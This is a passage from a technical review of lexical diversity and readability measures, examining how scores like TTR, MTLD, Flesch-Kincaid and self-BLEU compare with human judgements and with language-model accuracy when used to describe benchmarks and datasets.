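Another remedy is to exclude texts that are too short to score reliably, as Hoang and colleagues did with conversations of fewer than 100 patient tokens. However, this changes which patients the average describes. Hoang and colleagues cite research finding that people with depression tend to speak in shorter utterances, so the rule may exclude some of the most typical conversations.

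In a benchmark of short questions such as PoVisLE, the same rule would leave at most a few unusually long ones.

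## Comparisons with human judgements of diversity and reading ease

To test whether a score matches what people mean by a varied vocabulary or an easy text, researchers ask people to rate texts, or record how they read them, and compare the results with the scores. A score that stays the same at every text length can still differ from people's judgements.

### The dimensions of lexical diversity

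Scott Jarvis, who tested MTLD with McCarthy, argues that lexical diversity is more than the absence of repetition, and that researchers should judge a measure by how well it predicts people's ratings. The current version of this theory has seven dimensions. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, measure six of them:

| Dimension | Meaning | Measure |
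|---|---|---|
| Volume | Length of the text | Number of tokens |
| Abundance | Number of different words | Number of lemmas |
| Variety | Absence of repetition | MATTR with a 50-word window |
| Evenness | How equally the tokens are spread over the types | Index based on Shannon's diversity index |
| Disparity | How much the words differ from each other | Average number of words that share a meaning |
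| Dispersion | Distance between repetitions of a word | Repetitions within 20 words of each other |

The seventh, specialness, is the presence of particular words that make a text seem much more diverse.

TTR measures variety, but it also depends on volume because it falls as a text gets longer. It does not measure evenness. A 20-word text in which five words occur four times each has a TTR of 0.25, as does a 20-word text in which one word occurs 16 times and four others occur once each. HD-D depends on the frequency of each word, so it would give these two texts different scores. MTLD reflects some dispersion as well as variety, because repetitions that are close together end a factor sooner. None of the three measures reflects disparity.

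Two sets of texts can rank differently on different dimensions of lexical diversity. Kendro and colleagues had four versions of ChatGPT write 30 essays each on the same examination prompt. GPT-4 wrote longer essays than GPT-4.5 and used more distinct words, but GPT-4.5's essays had the higher MATTR.

### Ratings of vocabulary

*Assessing the Validity of Lexical Diversity Indices Using Direct Judgements* (Kyle, Crossley and Jarvis, 2021) compared several indices with human ratings of lexical diversity in argumentative essays, 315 by native speakers of English and 300 by learners. According to a later summary by Kyle and colleagues, the ratings correlated at 0.602 with HD-D, 0.505 with MTLD and 0.492 with MATTR. Squaring these correlations shows that HD-D accounts for 36 per cent of the variation in ratings, and MTLD and MATTR for about a quarter each.

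Abundance predicted the ratings best, followed by volume and then variety. Abundance and variety together explained 74 per cent of the variation. Readers therefore gave considerable weight to how many different words an essay contained, which MTLD and MATTR are designed to exclude.

These ratings could reflect overall writing quality rather than vocabulary. Jarvis tested this in earlier studies, in which groups of 11 to 21 language teachers and linguistics students rated 50 to 60 short retellings of a story. Scrambling the words had little effect on the ratings, according to Vanhove, Bonvin and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting perceptions of the lexical richness of short French, German, and Portuguese texts*.

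Vanhove and colleagues worked with texts closer in length to benchmark questions. The 3,060 texts, by children aged 8 to 10, had a median length of 33 to 39 words, depending on the language. Between 3 and 18 untrained native speakers rated the vocabulary of each text on a nine-point scale, without being given a definition of richness. Their average ratings were fairly consistent, with reliabilities of 0.71 for Portuguese, 0.79 for French and 0.90 for German.

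Text length was the strongest of six predictors, and MTLD had only a small effect. Most of the texts were shorter than the 100 words recommended for MTLD, which may be part of the reason. Root TTR did almost as well on its own as models with more than a hundred predictors. For the German texts, the formula was:

predicted rating = 0.77 + 1.03 × (lemmas / √tokens)

A text of nine different words has a predicted rating of 3.9, while one of 36 words with 27 lemmas is predicted to score 5.4. However, the shorter text has the higher TTR, counted on lemmas, at 1.0 compared with 0.75. Averaging TTR across items could therefore rank a benchmark of very short questions above one whose questions people would consider richer.

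Root TTR's success does not make it a better measure of variety, because it was strongly correlated with text length in these data and Vanhove and colleagues could not tell how much of its accuracy came from length. A benchmark author who wants to exclude length still needs HD-D, MTLD or MATTR, but these measure only part of what people perceive. The raters in all these studies judged single texts by one writer, and people may judge a set of test questions differently.

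### Diversity of form and diversity of content

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, studied sets of short texts and distinguished diversity of form (how something is said) from diversity of content (what is said). One of their examples is a question from someone who missed the first 20 minutes of something. The replies "Not much" and "It was pretty dull" differ in form but give the same answer, while "Why do you even care?" also differs in content.

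Tevet and Berant's first experiment varied temperature, a setting of language models. Raising it makes a model choose less probable words more often. Models wrote story endings, replies to online comments and completions of three-word openings at 100 temperatures. Distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one to five words, had correlations with temperature of 0.76, 0.89 and 0.91 for the three tasks. Human ratings of diversity had lower correlations with temperature, from 0.69 to 0.81. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the form of a text.

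The second experiment varied the diversity of content while keeping diversity of form high. For each prompt, a crowd worker wrote five responses that differed as much as possible in content and structure. The same worker then chose one response and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. This produced 200 sets for each task, half with high content diversity and half with low. The table shows the share of sets each method classified correctly with the best possible cut-off score, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Sentence-BERT is a language model that compares sentences by meaning.

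| Task | Distinct-n | Sentence-BERT | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replies to comments | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Three-word openings | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Distinct-n did better than guessing but worse than people on every task, partly because it was near its maximum for both kinds of set. In the example about the missed 20 minutes, the five answers with different content contain 20 bigrams, all distinct. The five with the same content contain 15, and only the common phrase "it was" occurs twice. The unique-bigram ratios are therefore 1.0 and 0.93.

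People also make mistakes when they judge diversity. In pilot tests, raters gave low diversity scores to sets of poor quality, so the later instructions were to ignore quality. Raters who were asked to judge only form still gave somewhat higher scores to sets with more varied content.

This experiment is directly relevant to benchmarks that use a language model to rewrite templated questions, because the crowd workers produced the sets with low content diversity by rewriting. A high distinct-2 after rewriting is therefore not evidence that the questions differ in content. Tevet and Berant found it almost impossible to vary the content of responses without changing their form, although changing one word in a question template can do this.

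### Lowering the grade without making a text easier

Readability formulas have a similar weakness, because a writer can change sentence length and syllable count without making a text easier to understand. According to Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) showed that easy manipulations improved scores without substantially improving readability.

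An invented example shows how large the effect can be:

> The museum closed early because the heating had failed, and the visitors who had already paid received a refund.

This sentence has 19 words and 30 syllables, for a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 10.5. Adding full stops lowers the grade to 4.5:

> The museum closed early. Because the heating had failed. And the visitors. Who had already paid. Received a refund.

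Both versions use the same words, but the second is harder to follow. Replacing "visitors" with "wights", an archaic word for people, would remove two syllables and lower the grade of either version by another 1.2.

Such edits matter most when someone uses the grade as a target. If benchmark developers tell a model to write questions at a fifth-grade level and then keep only those that score at that level, some may pass because of their punctuation.

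### Ratings of reading ease

Cachola and colleagues tested eight readability formulas against existing ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers for general readers. People had scored the summaries' reading ease from 1 to 5. The team also surveyed 18 papers on such summaries, in which the Flesch-Kincaid grade was the most popular measure.

The correlation with the ratings was 0.16 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade, 0.29 for Flesch Reading Ease and 0.37 for Dale-Chall, the best formula, which uses a list of familiar words. The best of five language models reached 0.56 when prompted to rate the same summaries. With 60 summaries, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the Flesch-Kincaid correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.4, which is moderate at most.

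One summary describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated it 4.05 out of 5 on average, but most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The long medical term raises the grade level, and the formulas count the explanation that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease" only as a few more words.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 measures on five sets of English texts. The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between the measures and the difficulty level of each text, ignoring the sign. The last column gives the result for the best of three ways of prompting a language model for a rating.

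| Texts | Source of the difficulty level | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Number of difficult words | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | Three versions by a science writer | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 literary and informational excerpts | Readers' comparisons of pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 | Labels from three readers each | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
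| 117 explanations chosen by researchers | Three educational levels | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 science lessons and solutions | School grade | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

For the excerpts, a correlation of 0.36 means that the grade puts about 68 per cent of pairs in the same order as readers, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A count of difficult words did better than the grade on four of the five sets.

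Only the second and third rows clearly rest on readers' judgements of the texts. The first row comes from the same research project as the 60 summaries in Cachola and colleagues' study, so the two weak results for scientific summaries are not independent. In that row, the more difficult versions had slightly shorter sentences on average. This may explain why Reading Ease did better than the grade in both studies, since it gives sentence length less weight.

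The last row uses ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark for school science. Belem and colleagues scored the lecture and worked solution that accompany each question, not the question itself. The result therefore suggests that teaching material for older pupils tends to have a higher grade, but it does not show that the grade can identify harder questions.

Belem and colleagues also classified the reasons people gave for their labels on 90 of the GPT-4 explanations. Wording was the most common reason, which partly supports the use of word-based formulas. But readers also cited factors that a formula based on sentence length and syllables cannot detect. Those who chose the elementary level mentioned helpful examples and analogies, and those who chose a higher level mentioned the school or university course in which the topic usually appears.

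### Eye tracking

Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, used eye tracking to measure how easily 638 adults read texts, rather than relying on ratings given afterwards. The texts were 162 paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, each in its original form and in a version simplified by language teachers. No participant saw both versions of a paragraph.

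Simplification reduced the time spent looking at each word by an average of 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for non-native speakers. The researchers tested how well 20 methods, including the Flesch-Kincaid grade, predicted the gain in reading ease from the original version of a text to the simplified one. Comparing versions of the same text keeps the subject matter nearly constant. The readability formulas were all poor predictors, and so were current language models prompted for a rating. A language model that imitates people's ratings well may therefore still be a poor guide to how smoothly people read.

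Simple properties of words, such as their length and frequency in the language, did better. Surprisal, which is high when a language model gives a word a low probability in its context, was usually the best overall.

### Where readability formulas work

The formulas do much better when the texts were written for clearly different audiences. Trokhymovych, Sen and Gerlach (2024), in *An Open Multilingual System for Scoring Readability of Wikipedia*, compared the opening sections of standard English Wikipedia articles with simpler articles on the same subjects. Flesch Reading Ease identified the easier text in 86.8 per cent of pairs from Simple English Wikipedia and 93.5 per cent of pairs from Vikidia, a children's encyclopedia. It also correctly ordered 91.5 per cent of news articles from OneStopEnglish, a collection with three versions of each article.

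These tests treat the order the writers intended as the correct one. Writers who simplify a text usually shorten its sentences and words, which favours a formula based on those two properties. Gruteke Klein and colleagues took their paragraphs from the same collection of news articles. Reading Ease can therefore usually identify the version meant to be simpler, but formulas of this kind are poor at predicting how much easier people will find it to read.

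Success also depends on the language. The same test on Vikidia gave only 59.4 per cent for Armenian and 67.3 per cent for Basque. It used each language's own version of the formula where one existed and the English version otherwise.

For English, this evidence supports comparing average scores between large groups of ordinary prose texts that differ widely in style. A benchmark author could reasonably use the grade to show that one set of reading passages resembles children's articles and another an adult encyclopedia. The evidence does not support ranking individual questions within one examination or interpreting a one-grade difference between two benchmarks.

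Within those limits, the formulas take little compute and are easy to interpret, since anyone can trace a change in the score to sentence length or syllable count. Ratings by a language model require a model run for every text and are harder to explain. They can also be coarse. When Belem and colleagues asked a model to rate the science lessons from 0 to 100, 81 per cent of its ratings fell on three values.

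### Human readers and language models

These studies all compare the scores with people's judgements or behaviour. Even perfect agreement would show only how varied or readable a benchmark is for human readers. A long sentence that slows a person down might have no effect on a model's answer.

The eye-tracking results suggest some overlap between language models and human readers, since people tend to read more slowly at words to which a model assigns low probability. But predicting the next word is a different task from answering a question correctly.

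## What scores published for benchmarks and other datasets show about variety

Authors who publish a diversity score usually want to show that their items differ from one another, in wording or in task. Two invented benchmarks show how badly a pooled TTR can serve that purpose. In the first, every item follows one template, with a new name, object and town each time:

> If Anna buys nine lamps and then loses four, how many remain in Leeds today?

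Twelve of the template's 15 words are fixed and all different, and the other three are new in each item. One hundred items therefore have 1,500 tokens and 12 + 300 = 312 types, for a pooled TTR of 0.21. The average TTR per item is 1.0, the highest possible, because no item repeats a word. Yet every item sets the same task, and the answer is always five. The second benchmark has 100 different tasks, such as sorting a list, reading a timetable or spotting a contradiction. It uses only 200 plain words in 1,500 tokens, so its pooled TTR is 0.13, which makes it look less varied than the single template.

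The other two measures reflect the template's repetition more clearly. Eight of the template's 14 word pairs recur in every item, so its unique-bigram ratio is 608/1,400, or 0.43, which is low for such a short text. When the items are joined into one text, a factor ends about every 24 words, giving an MTLD of about 24, well below that of ordinary prose. But a reader who sees only one published figure, often the average TTR, cannot tell the two benchmarks apart.

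### GenTREC and the effect of document length

A test collection for search engines contains documents, search topics and a record of which documents are relevant to each topic. GenTREC is one whose 96,196 documents were all the work of GPT-3.5. Türkmen and colleagues compared it with an older collection of news and government documents by human writers:

| Per document | GenTREC | Human-written collection |
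|---|---|---|
| Average number of words | 465 | 535 |
| Standard deviation of the number of words | 122 | 1,867 |
| Average number of different words | 204 | 239 |
| Mean TTR | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mean MTLD | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| Mean HD-D | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Document length could explain the gap in TTR, even though the machine-written documents are shorter on average, which should raise their TTR. The human-written documents range from two words to more than a million. A few huge documents raise the average length, while the many short ones raise the average TTR. A ten-word notice with a TTR of 1.0 counts as much towards the mean as a 10,000-word report with a TTR of 0.15.

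Dividing the average number of different words by the average number of words weights each document by its length. The result is 0.44 for GenTREC and 0.45 for the human-written collection, so the gap almost disappears. The spread of document lengths could therefore account for most of the difference in mean TTR. GenTREC's published mean of 0.39 is also oddly low, since averaging the documents' individual ratios would normally give at least 0.44. Türkmen and colleagues may have counted words differently in the two calculations.

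The gap in MTLD is better evidence because MTLD depends less on text length. It suggests that GPT-3.5 repeated words somewhat sooner than the human writers did, although very short documents make the human average less reliable. The gap in HD-D is little more than one extra distinct word in a sample of 42 words.

All of these scores measure repetition within a single document. Türkmen and colleagues attribute the human collection's higher diversity to its many authors and news outlets, but the number of authors doesn't directly affect an average of scores calculated separately for each document.

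Türkmen and colleagues also measured variety between documents. Using BERTopic, a program that groups documents by content, they found 945 topics in GenTREC and an average of 927 in samples of the same size from the human-written collection. The topics in GenTREC were also further apart. On this evidence, the machine-written collection covers at least as wide a range of subjects, even though it scored lower on every measure of lexical diversity. Part of that range was deliberate, since 59,804 of the documents are on random topics that the researchers added to enlarge the collection.

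An earlier pilot study by the same team compared documents directly. The median similarity between pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.125 when GPT-3.5 wrote successive documents in one chat and 0.055 when each document had a new chat. A builder can use a result like this to choose the generation method that produces less overlap.

Low TTR can still reveal a fault inside individual items. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) examines translation tests for which three language models wrote the source texts in Aymara and Bemba, two languages with little training data. All three models had lower TTRs than human writers. Many of the lowest TTRs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 came from texts that had degenerated into abnormal repetition. Each model translated its own degenerate texts better than the other models did, which inflated its score on its own test. Checking the TTR of each item would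 have given a benchmark builder a reason to read the texts with the lowest values.

### Repeated openings in SlopBench

"Slop" is a common name for stiff, repetitive machine writing. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) tried to rank 18 models by how much slop they produce. The models answered 112 requests for emails, essays, workplace chat messages and social posts, up to ten times each. MTLD was a candidate measure, on the assumption that lower lexical diversity means more slop.

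Every model had a higher average MTLD than the human writing in every domain, 72 comparisons in all. Some of the gap may come from length, since the human corpora for social posts and chat consist of very short messages. Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths are similar. The human emails had an average MTLD of 101.5, and the models' averages ranged from 107.3 to 149.8.

Kendro and colleagues also found higher scores for machine-written text. Essays by four versions of ChatGPT averaged 43.0 different words per 50-word window, compared with 38.5 for human writers. The opposite result for GenTREC may be due to its older model or to the human texts chosen for comparison. A claim that machine-written items are more or less diverse than human ones needs to specify the model and the human texts.

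A more useful measure in SlopBench was the share of a model's answers to one request that begin with the same five words. It runs from 0, when every opening is different, to 100, when all are identical. Mistral Large scored 91.2, so about nine in ten of its answers to a typical request opened identically. The median model scored 48.7. Yet Mistral Large ranked in the middle on MTLD.

The two results are compatible because the MTLD of one answer does not depend on what the other nine contain. Joining the ten answers before computing MTLD would not lower the score much. With an MTLD of 120, a factor contains about 34 repeated words. A shared opening adds at most five more every hundred words or so, and some of those, such as "for" and "you", would have recurred anyway. The effect on the pooled unique-bigram ratio is similarly small, because a five-word opening contains only four of the 99 pairs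 in a 100-word answer. Readers notice the repetition because it always comes at the start of an answer.

Counts of repeated openings can be hard to interpret. Many emails began by greeting the recipient named in the request, as is normal. When Roongta and colleagues removed greetings and headings, Mistral Large's score fell only to 90.0. Some requests also leave little choice of opening. In one email task, 78 per cent of all the answers began with the same five words. In a benchmark, a fixed opening may likewise be a deliberate instruction, such as "Choose the correct answer", and does not show how varied the rest of the item is.

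### Tweets and book fragments in ABCDE

ABCDE is a collection of more than 400 million short texts for research on emotion and behaviour. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, joined all the texts from each source and computed MTLD and MATTR on the result, with a 50-word window for MATTR:

| Source | Average tokens per text | MTLD | MATTR |
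|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 20.8 | 252.3 | 0.88 |
| Blogs | 199.6 | 107.4 | 0.83 |
| Reddit | 117.8 | 91.5 | 0.81 |
| Machine-written text | 258.7 | 30.6 | 0.67 |
| Five-word fragments of fiction | 5.0 | 6.2 | 0.09 |

In the table, tweets score forty times as high as English fiction for lexical diversity. Both extreme scores result from how the texts were divided and joined.

A factor of 252 words covers about twelve tweets. Each tweet is probably by a different person on a different subject, so the vocabulary changes about every 21 words. The score for Twitter therefore reflects these changes of subject as much as the vocabulary within any tweet. A benchmark of short, unrelated questions should score high for the same reason when its items are joined.

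Duplication explains the low score for books better than the fixed length of the fragments, which Wahle and colleagues give as the cause. The 177.1 million fragments include only 1.74 million different ones, so each occurs about 100 times on average. If the copies are next to each other in the file, the joined text repeats each five-word fragment many times in a row. Short length alone cannot be the cause, because unrelated five-word fragments would introduce new words even faster than tweets do.

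The published scores are consistent with this explanation. When five different words repeat in a loop, the running TTR falls to 5/7, or 0.71, at the seventh word, so every factor has seven words. A fragment that contains a repeat, such as "the end of the day", gives factors of five words on average. The published MTLD of 6.2 lies between these two lengths. A 50-word window would contain only four or five different words, for a MATTR of 0.08 to 0.10, and the published value is 0.09. The scores for books seem to reflect the order of the fragments in a file rather than the vocabulary of fiction, and shuffling the fragments would probably raise the scores greatly.

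The order of the texts has little effect on the low score for machine-written text, because those texts average 259 tokens and most 50-word windows fall inside a single text. The score is low because of the mix of texts in the category, which combines 15 datasets, including chat replies, reasoning traces and TinyStories, a set of children's stories in deliberately simple language. Its MATTR of 0.67 is far below the 0.86 of the ChatGPT essays, so a single figure for machine-written text depends mostly on which texts a researcher includes.

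### Comparing each maths problem with its nearest neighbour

*A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (Miao, Liang and Su, 2021) introduced ASDiv, a set of 2,305 primary-school math problems, and a score that directly measures how much each problem differs from the rest.

The score uses BLEU, a measure from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1. BLEU is high when two texts share many words and many sequences of two, three and four words. Before computing it, Miao and colleagues remove very common words, reduce the others to their dictionary forms, and replace people's names and quantities with placeholders. They then find the most similar other problem of the same type:

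lexicon diversity of a problem = 1 − (highest BLEU with any other problem)

BLEU can depend on which text comes first, so the metric averages the two directions. A problem scores 0 if another problem differs from it only in names and numbers. A dataset's score is the mean over its problems.

There was a great deal of duplication. MathQA, a much larger dataset of 37,000 problems, scored only 0.05, because 85 per cent of its problems had a twin. One group of 105 problems shared a single sentence pattern. Three smaller datasets had twins for 20 to 28 per cent of their problems. ASDiv had none and scored 0.49, partly because Miao and colleagues used the same score to discard or rewrite problems that were too similar.

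Using the nearest neighbour improves on a pooled TTR because one close copy is enough to give a problem a low score, however large the dataset. But the method still depends on exact words. After preparation, the question about Anna's lamps becomes "[name] buy [number] lamp lose [number] many remain Leeds today". Another item from the template shares eight of these ten words, five of nine pairs, three of eight triples and one of seven sequences of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of those four fractions, 0.39, so the diversity score is 0.61. The single template scores higher than ASDiv. It would score 0 if only the names and numbers changed, but the method counts new objects and towns as variety.

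Problems with similar wording can also require different solutions. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) introduced SVAMP, a dataset of 1,000 variations on 100 problems from ASDiv. In one kind of variation, Jack still gives pens to Mary, but the question is how many pens Mary has rather than how many Jack has. This one-word change means the solution requires addition instead of subtraction.

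SVAMP scores 0.22 for lexicon diversity, compared with 0.50 for the arithmetic part of ASDiv, but it contains more forms of equation (26 compared with 19) in slightly fewer problems. Patel and colleagues conclude that lexical diversity is not a reliable measure of a dataset's quality and that the structure of the problems may matter more.

Miao and colleagues argue that their diversity score is related to how well programs solve the problems. One solver was indeed right more often on a part of MathQA with a low diversity score (86 per cent) than on the arithmetic part of ASDiv (68 per cent). But it was right only 36 per cent of the time on the whole of ASDiv, which has almost the same diversity score as the arithmetic part. The whole dataset includes kinds of problem that the solver was not designed for, such as geometry and common divisors.

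### The Data Quality Index

Mishra, Arunkumar and colleagues (2020), in *DQI*, proposed a broader index of a dataset's quality. Their concern was that models can exploit accidental patterns, such as a word that usually accompanies one answer, instead of doing the task. The index has seven components:

- the size of the vocabulary relative to the number of items
- how evenly words and phrases occur across the dataset
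- how similar in meaning the items are to one another
- how similar the words within a sentence are
- how similar the parts of one item are, such as a statement and the conclusion drawn from it
- how evenly words and phrases occur under each answer label
- how similar the test items are to the training items

Even in a dataset with a rich vocabulary, a model may be able to guess answers from single words. If "not" appears mostly in items whose answer is "false", for example, a model can guess well from that word alone. A score pooled over all items can't detect this pattern, but the component for answer labels addresses it.

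The vocabulary component has the same weakness as TTR. Its main term divides the number of types by the number of items, which gives 3.12 for the lamp template and 2.00 for the hundred different tasks. The components for similarity between items should correct this ranking, but only if they have enough weight. Like TTR, the main term also falls as a dataset grows.

That weight is not fixed. In a shorter paper the same year, Mishra and colleagues state that the formula for combining the components depends on the task and dataset and must be tuned experimentally. For one type of task, the index has 20 sub-components and 133 terms. Two benchmark papers could therefore report Data Quality Index figures that are not comparable.

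The evidence that the index works is also indirect. Mishra and colleagues compared it on four datasets with AFLite, a program that filters out items it classifies as solvable from accidental patterns. They expected the items that AFLite keeps to score higher than those it removes. On many sub-components the kept items did not score higher, and Mishra and colleagues interpret these disagreements as AFLite's mistakes. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, the two methods gave conflicting results for half of the items AFLite kept and half of those it removed, as random sorting would. Without a third source of evidence, such as people's judgements of the same items, the comparison cannot show which method is wrong.

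### Compression, self-BLEU and embedding distance

Several simpler measures also apply to a whole set of texts. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) compared them on six language models' summaries of news articles, and on the articles and summaries that journalists wrote.

The compression ratio is the size of a text file divided by its size after compression with gzip, a program that replaces repeated strings with short references to earlier ones. Repetitive text compresses more, so a higher ratio means less variety. The ratio is quick to compute. Shaib and colleagues found that it correlates moderately to strongly with most other measures based on repeated words and phrases, including those in the TTR family, so reporting several of those measures together adds little.

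Compression ratios still depend on text length. The journalists' articles, which average 452 words, had a ratio of 2.62, while their 52-word summaries had a ratio of 2.28. When the researchers cut all the texts to the same length, the ratios were 2.27 and 2.19, so most of the difference came from length. Roongta and colleagues tried the compression ratio for SlopBench but dropped it because the models' confidence intervals overlapped.

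Gzip also has a limited range, since it searches only the previous 32 kilobytes for a match, or about 5,000 words of English. If someone appended a complete copy of a 10,000-word benchmark to the original, every repeated passage would be out of range and the compression ratio would hardly change. Like MTLD, the ratio can miss duplicates that are far apart, and it depends on the order of the items.

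Self-BLEU uses BLEU to measure how similar the texts in a dataset are to each other, so a higher score means less variety. Shaib and colleagues found that it correlated little with text length and only weakly with the compression ratio, so it adds information that they don't provide. However, papers define it differently. Shaib and colleagues average the similarity of all pairs of texts, while *PBBQ*, the Persian bias benchmark, defines it by comparing each text with all the others at once, so a phrase counts as shared if any other text contains it.

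Self-BLEU can differ greatly depending on whether each item is compared with all the others at once or BLEU is averaged over pairs of items. Two items from the lamp template have a BLEU of 0.54, so a benchmark made from that template has a self-BLEU of 0.54 under either definition. If a benchmark instead has 100 such templates with 100 items each, and no phrases in common between templates, comparing each item with all the others at once still gives 0.54, because each item has 99 near-copies. But 99 per cent of pairs come from different templates and have a BLEU of zero, so the average over pairs is about 0.005.

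The six models' news summaries in Shaib and colleagues' study scored between 0 and 0.047, so a value near zero is normal for short texts on different subjects. A low average over pairs of texts is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark avoids templates.

Shaib and colleagues recommend reporting a third measure, self-repetition, which counts how often the four-word sequences in one text occur in others. It correlates only moderately with the compression ratio. They also recommend compressing the sequence of parts of speech, such as "determiner, adjective, noun", instead of the words. This version detected the most differences between human and machine writing. It is also the most promising of the group for detecting templates, because replacing "lamps" with "chairs" leaves the sequence unchanged.

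Measures based on meaning should in principle detect items with the same meaning but different wording. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a program computes the distances between the embeddings. As with BLEU, the average distance can hide small groups of near-copies, but measuring each text's distance to its nearest neighbour reveals them.

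Measuring variety with embeddings has had mixed results so far. BERTScore, which uses embeddings of individual words, barely varied in Shaib and colleagues' study, where the average similarity was between 0.67 and 0.70 for all six models on one set of articles. Tevet and Berant found that embeddings of whole sentences separated varied from uniform content better than distinct-n did. Even a good embedding may group items by subject rather than by task. The two questions about Jack's and Mary's pens would be close together, although one requires subtraction and the other addition.

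All of these conclusions that measures capture separate information come from English news summaries, without human ratings of diversity. A measure that correlates weakly with the others captures something they don't, but that may not be variety.

Comparing every pair also takes time. Shaib and colleagues estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions, depending on the measure. Most benchmarks are much smaller, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so 2,000 items would take roughly 5 to 75 minutes at the same speed.

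A list of the most common phrases is easier to compute and interpret. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that 59 per cent of the texts in TinyStories contain "once upon a time". For their own dataset, SimpleStories, they told the model which letter and part of speech each story should begin with. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", occurs in 7.5 per cent of stories. SimpleStories also had a lower compression ratio and self-BLEU than TinyStories, even though its stories are longer, which would normally raise the compression ratio. In the lamp benchmark, such a list would show that every item contains "how many remain in".

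### Labels for tasks

The most direct way to show that tasks vary is to label each one by type and count the types. Miao and colleagues had a research assistant assign each ASDiv problem to one of 24 types, such as subtraction, ratio or unit conversion, and found no errors in a check of 480 labels. Under a scheme like this, the lamp benchmark has one type of task and the benchmark with the plain vocabulary has many. The count depends on how finely the scheme divides the tasks, so only benchmarks labeled with the same scheme can be compared.

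When a language model writes the items, builders often label them with the instructions they gave the model. These labels are weaker evidence of variety, because the model may not have followed the instructions. Finke and colleagues asked another model to identify the topic, theme, style and narrative feature of 200 stories from lists of options. It chose the intended topic for 49 per cent of the stories but the intended style for only 14.5 per cent. Both figures are above chance, and a better judge might score higher, but the stories may vary less in style than the instructions did. In GenTREC, none of the 48 documents written for a search topic about attacks by Africanised bees described an actual attack.

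Items with the same correct label can still differ in difficulty. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to write new versions of two human-written reading tests, one on negation and one on reasoning with quantities. After much revision of the prompts, 73 per cent of the negation questions and 89 per cent of the quantity questions met the original guidelines. The model also edited passages and questions so that the answers would change, and researchers generally judged these edits to follow the guidelines better than the human ones. Yet the language models tested scored higher on the machine-written versions than on the human-written ones, and their ranking differed between the two.

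## Studies that correlate the scores with model accuracy

Researchers can test directly whether a readability or diversity score indicates item difficulty. They score each item, record whether a set of models answers it correctly, and correlate the scores with accuracy. If higher-scoring items are harder for models, the correlation should be negative.

### What can distort the correlation

Text length and subject matter usually vary along with the score. If a benchmark's law questions have longer sentences than its geography questions, and models are worse at law, the Flesch-Kincaid grade will correlate with errors even if sentence length has no effect on the answers.

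*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes a similar case in models' answers. The apparent link between denser Spanish prose and more correct answers disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Average answer length had a correlation of 0.78 with correctness across models.

The effect of length can depend on the type of task. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, had GPT-4o answer paraphrases of 369,837 questions from 13 datasets. Overall, longer questions had a lower risk of error (a correlation of −0.27). But the risk rose with length among questions that models had to answer in their own words, and it stayed low among questions whose answer appears in a given passage. The overall correlation therefore probably reflects which types of task have long questions.

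A narrow range of scores can make a real correlation look weaker. If grade and accuracy had a correlation of −0.50 across all kinds of English text, a benchmark whose grades were only a third as spread out would show one of about −0.19.

Accuracy near 100 per cent has a similar effect, because few errors are left to explain. In a standard statistical model of right and wrong answers, a relationship that produces a correlation of 0.24 when a language model gets half the items right produces 0.14 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.08 at 99 per cent.

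### Reading passages from seven sources

In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Saku Sugawara and colleagues avoided some of these problems by collecting new questions under uniform conditions. An earlier study by Sugawara's group also found no correlation between readability and difficulty, but it used existing datasets, in which experts, crowd workers or programs had written the questions. These differences in authorship could have affected the result.

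For the study, crowd workers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions, each about a different passage. The passages came in equal numbers from seven sources, ranging from children's stories to graduate admission exams. The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between human accuracy and the average accuracy of eight models. All eight were versions of RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which are much smaller than current language models, and four of them differed only in their random training seed.

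The correlation between a passage's Flesch-Kincaid grade and the gap was −0.08, so passages with higher grades had slightly smaller gaps, but the grade accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the variation in the gap. The correlations for passage length and average word frequency were 0.01 and 0.02.

The averages for each source show the same pattern:

| Source of passages | Human accuracy (%) | Model accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
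|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 91.4 | 72.3 | 19.0 |
| Middle- and high-school exams | 90.3 | 73.1 | 17.3 |
| Graduate admission exams | 89.2 | 73.7 | 15.5 |
| Wikipedia, science | 87.5 | 74.6 | 12.9 |
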